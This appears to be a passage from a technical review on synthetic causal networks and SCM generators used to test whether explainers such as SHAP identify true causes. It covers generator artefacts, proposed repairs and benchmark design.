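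*Synthetic data generation with probabilistic Bayesian Networks* (Gogoshin, Branciamore and Rodin, 2021) shows how far dense graphs outnumber sparse ones. For 16 variables in a fixed order, there are 120 graphs with one arrow, about 840 billion with eight, and on the order of 10³⁴ with 60. Sampling all densities evenly is impractical, so the tester has to choose a density on other grounds.

**Balanced outcomes.** Filling probability tables at random has side effects too. Suppose a binary root has a uniformly drawn probability of being 1, and its child's table has uniformly drawn entries. Gogoshin and colleagues prove that the child's overall probability z then has the density

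$$f(z) = 2\,[-z\ln z - (1-z)\ln(1-z)]$$

The probability density is highest at z = 1/2 and falls to zero at both ends. With more parents, the distribution approaches a bell curve around the middle. In a simulated network of eight three-valued variables, the last variables clustered around equal probabilities for all three values.

By this formula, a variable with one parent has a probability below 10% or above 90% in only 7.5% of draws, compared with 20% for a root. These tests therefore include few rare outcomes with known causes, such as fraud or an uncommon disease, and discarding unbalanced targets leaves even fewer. The effect on the credit given to features is smaller. In a linear model, the mean absolute Shapley value of a binary feature is 2z(1 − z) times its weight. For the same weight, this is 17% larger on average for a variable with one parent than for a root.

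As the section on generators explained, the average effect of each parent shrinks as a random conditional probability table grows, and interactions between parents come to dominate. The table below shows how this affects SHAP. The calculations assume an exact classifier, a target without children, uniformly drawn conditional probabilities, and independent parents that are 0 or 1 equally often.

| Parents | Typical average effect of one parent | Share of the parents' joint influence due to average effects | Share of a parent's mean squared Shapley value due to its average effect |
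|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 43% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 16% | 34% |

When a node in a random network has five parents, about two-thirds of a parent's mean squared Shapley value comes from interactions, which average out in the total effects. SHAP could therefore describe the classifier perfectly and still rank the parents differently from the ground truth. Real risk factors probably have more consistent effects than these parents, which raise the risk in about half of all circumstances and lower it in the rest. Smoking, for example, generally raises the risk of lung cancer.

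Gogoshin and colleagues suggest varying the concentration parameter α of the Dirichlet distribution from which the probability tables are drawn. A generator could instead fix each variable's overall probabilities and then search for tables that produce them, but this may be too slow for studies that need millions of networks. Neither method alone keeps a parent's influence consistent across the values of the other parents. Computing each variable's probability as a sigmoid of a weighted sum of its parents does, but it excludes rules such as XOR.

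### Repairs for linear networks

*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator that standardises variables during generation instead of afterwards. It computes a variable from its parents and noise, scales it to mean 0 and variance 1, and only then uses it to compute the next variable. In the five-variable chain, every correlation between neighbours becomes 0.71, and the R² values become 0.50, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.50. Both sets of values are the same from either end of the chain, so they no longer reveal its direction.

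They prove that, under mild assumptions, linear relationships in these models don't become deterministic in large graphs. They also prove that if the graph has no loops, even ignoring the arrows' directions, knowing the range of the weights doesn't help distinguish it from its equivalents. Knowing the range can help when ordinary standardising is used instead.

Ormaniec and colleagues keep the means and standard deviations from the undisturbed data when they intervene. Recomputing them would remove the shift that a tester needs to measure causal effects.

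Given a graph, the DaO method of Andrews and Kummerfeld draws a correlation matrix uniformly from all those compatible with the graph, adding one variable at a time, and then works out the weights and noise from it. The user has no settings to adjust, so cannot choose ones that favour a particular method.

For two variables joined by an arrow, DaO makes every correlation between −1 and 1 equally likely. The common recipe, with weights between 0.5 and 2 and a noise variance of 1, produces only correlations between 0.45 and 0.89 in absolute value. More than half of the correlations DaO draws fall outside that range.

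DaO weakens the R² pattern without removing it. In graphs of 20 variables with an average of ten neighbours each, the rank correlation between R² and the causal order was 0.26 in absolute value, compared with 0.86 for the common recipe. DaO also produces many weak arrows, so a ranking of true effects would contain many near-ties. Andrews and Kummerfeld say that their data don't resemble brain scans, climate records, gene data or health records. They offer DaO as a neutral benchmark for when nothing is known about the field of application.

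*Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (Herman, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) argues that several repairs overcorrect. Rescaling every variable so that its parents explain exactly half its variance, an option in graphical_models, produced a reversed R² pattern as strong as the original one. Standardising during generation also reversed the pattern, but only in denser graphs. The paper reports that DaO data also have strongly reversed varsortability, which is hard to reconcile with DaO's equal variances.

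Their own generator is meant to meet three conditions: the results shouldn't depend on units, an arrow's strength shouldn't depend on distant parts of the graph, and the ratios between weights and noise should have no built-in limits. They argue that data from an SCM should show a mild reversed pattern, so they don't aim for an R²-sortability of exactly 0.5.

Too few real datasets have been measured to show which pattern is normal. Reisach and colleagues measured an R²-sortability of 0.82 on the protein data, which is closer to the artefact than to its reverse. Herman and colleagues cite measurements on two real time series, one of river flows and one from a laboratory apparatus, that fell at opposite extremes. It would therefore be premature to adopt one recipe as the realistic one, but running the same test under two or three would at least show whether the ranking of explainers depends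 on the recipe.

The choice probably matters most for methods that learn from the patterns, such as ExplainerPFN. Causal SHAP uses the PC algorithm, which isn't sensitive to variance, but a version that used NOTEARS would be.

### The case for artificial tests

Random networks have many artefacts, but Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues argue in *Position*, a 2025 paper on causal machine learning, that real data is rarely an alternative. No real dataset contains the answers to counterfactual questions, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Randomised trials can measure average effects, but they are expensive and sometimes unethical.

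Poinsot and colleagues respond to critics who consider synthetic tests too artificial to be informative, and they accept much of the criticism. Researchers often design the data to test their own method, which can unintentionally favour it. A simulation includes only features that its designer knows how to model. Many tests use simple equations and a fixed graph, and satisfy all of the method's assumptions. Poinsot and colleagues argue that these problems call for better synthetic experiments, which vary more conditions and deliberately break assumptions.

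Poinsot and colleagues also show that adding real data doesn't remove the problem. RealCause, a widely used tool, trains a generative model on a real dataset and produces new data with a causal effect that the user specifies. On a standard benchmark with a true average effect of 4.02, its published error was 0.17. When Poinsot and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 random seeds, the average error was 0.38 and the largest was 1.77. Across 100 versions of the benchmark, the average error was 0.95 and the largest was 9.45. The ranking of the causal methods being tested also changed.

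A tester usually needs an artificial network to find out whether Shapley values identify causes, but not to find out whether SHAP estimates those values accurately. Anyone can query a trained model on altered inputs, and with few features the exact marginal Shapley values can be computed on real data.

### Declaring what the test covers

CausalProfiler, the generator by Panayiotou and colleagues, has the user declare a "space of interest" made up of a class of causal models, a class of causal questions and a class of data. The settings include the number of variables, the density of arrows, the share of hidden variables, the type of equation and the noise. The program then samples from that space to build the benchmark, so a result applies to a stated range of conditions and not just to a few chosen networks.

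It comes with a guarantee that, with flexible enough discrete mechanisms, every causal dataset in the declared space has some chance of appearing, though not necessarily an equal one. A structure that appears once in a million draws satisfies the guarantee but will be missing from almost every test. The current version also generates only observational data.

Researchers testing explainers could make the same kind of declaration and add how they chose the target, whether the features include the target's effects, which classifier they explained, and which definition of true contribution they used. These choices can matter more than the choice between LIME and SHAP, as they did in the Alberta thesis.

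*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether causal discovery results carry over from one kind of network to another. It has 1,000 synthetic SCMs, 100 based on real-world processes with named variables, and 100 based on scientific formulas, as well as real datasets with published graphs. Algorithm rankings shifted substantially between these groups, no method was best in all of them, and success on the synthetic SCMs didn't reliably transfer to the other groups.

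A pre-trained algorithm may do well because its training data came from the same generator as the test data, and any public benchmark can later become training data. Li and colleagues therefore published half of the benchmark's SCMs in each group and kept the rest for later evaluation.

Explainers such as ExplainerPFN may have learned patterns specific to their generator, so a strict test would hold out an entire family of graphs or equations, not just individual networks. Reporting scores by group, as CausalArena does, would also help with ordinary explainers, because a single average can hide the fact that a method fails whenever the features include effects of the target. CausalArena's trivial baseline, regression in a random order, is also worth copying.

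### Expert networks, fitted networks and real features

Researchers can also replace the random network with one that describes a real subject. ASIA, which Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published in 1988, has eight yes-or-no variables about lung disease. ALARM, the intensive-care network mentioned earlier, has 37 variables. Researchers draw data from these networks in the same way and still know every probability exactly.

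ASIA has features that random tables seldom produce. Its overall probability of tuberculosis is about 1%. By the density formula above, a variable with one parent and a uniformly filled table would have a probability that low in only about one of every 1,500 draws. ASIA also contains a variable that is "yes" exactly when the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. If this variable is the target, the two diseases determine its value, so the X-ray result adds no information. The usual rule for reading the Markov boundary from the graph would nevertheless include the X-ray, breathlessness and bronchitis. A tester who relied on the rule would mark down a correct explanation for leaving them out.

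The drawback is that each expert network is a single case. Gogoshin and colleagues consider benchmarks like ASIA and ALARM too limited to represent modern biological data with many variables. The probabilities in an expert network are also its creators' judgements, so what is exactly true of the sampled data may not be true of patients.

A network fitted to real data reproduces some of its frequencies and correlations, but the data often can't determine the arrows' directions. *Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data* (2020) describes fitting a network with the Chow-Liu algorithm, which finds the best-fitting tree. Each variable in the tree has at most one parent, so the network can't contain suppressors such as the sprinkler or interactions between causes.

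Any variable in such a tree can serve as the root, so a tree with 20 variables has 20 ways to direct the arrows. All 20 fit the data equally well, and the list of the target's causes therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of root.

In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the guarantees of their text-generation method hold only if the assumed causal model is correct. The method draws values from the causal model, has a language model write a document such as a clinical note around them, and checks that the document contains the right values. They found that the language model fails more often on unusual combinations of values, so discarding failed documents would remove rare cases from the data. The method instead keeps the values and asks for a new text. This approach could extend tests of explainers from tables to text classifiers.

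**Simulating only the outcome.** Flaxman and colleagues took real columns and computed an outcome from them. The features keep their real correlations, and the tester knows each feature's direct effect on the outcome. But the features' effects on one another remain unknown. If income affects debt and both enter the formula, the formula gives income's direct effect but not its total effect.

| Source of the data | What is realistic | What is uncertain |
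|---|---|---|
| Random network | Only what the tester builds in | Whether the results carry over to real data |
| Expert network | Variables, structure, rare events | Whether the results carry over to other networks |
| Network fitted to real data | Some frequencies and correlations | Direction of many arrows in the real system |
| Real features, simulated outcome | Relations among the features | Total effects that run through other features |
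| Real data with an agreed graph | All the data | Whether the graph is right, and the size of each effect |

*Causal Datasheet for Datasets* (2021) offers a compromise between random and fitted networks. Its tool generates random Bayesian networks that match a real dataset's number of rows, number of variables and number of values per variable, and it varies the properties that nobody can observe. The tool is meant to estimate how well algorithms would learn a network from the real data.

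To test explainers for a bank with 5,000 loan records and 12 features, a tester could generate several hundred networks of that size with different densities and strengths of dependence, and report the range of scores. Matching the correlations and the share of defaults as well would bring the networks closer to the bank's data, though the direction of some arrows would remain unknown.
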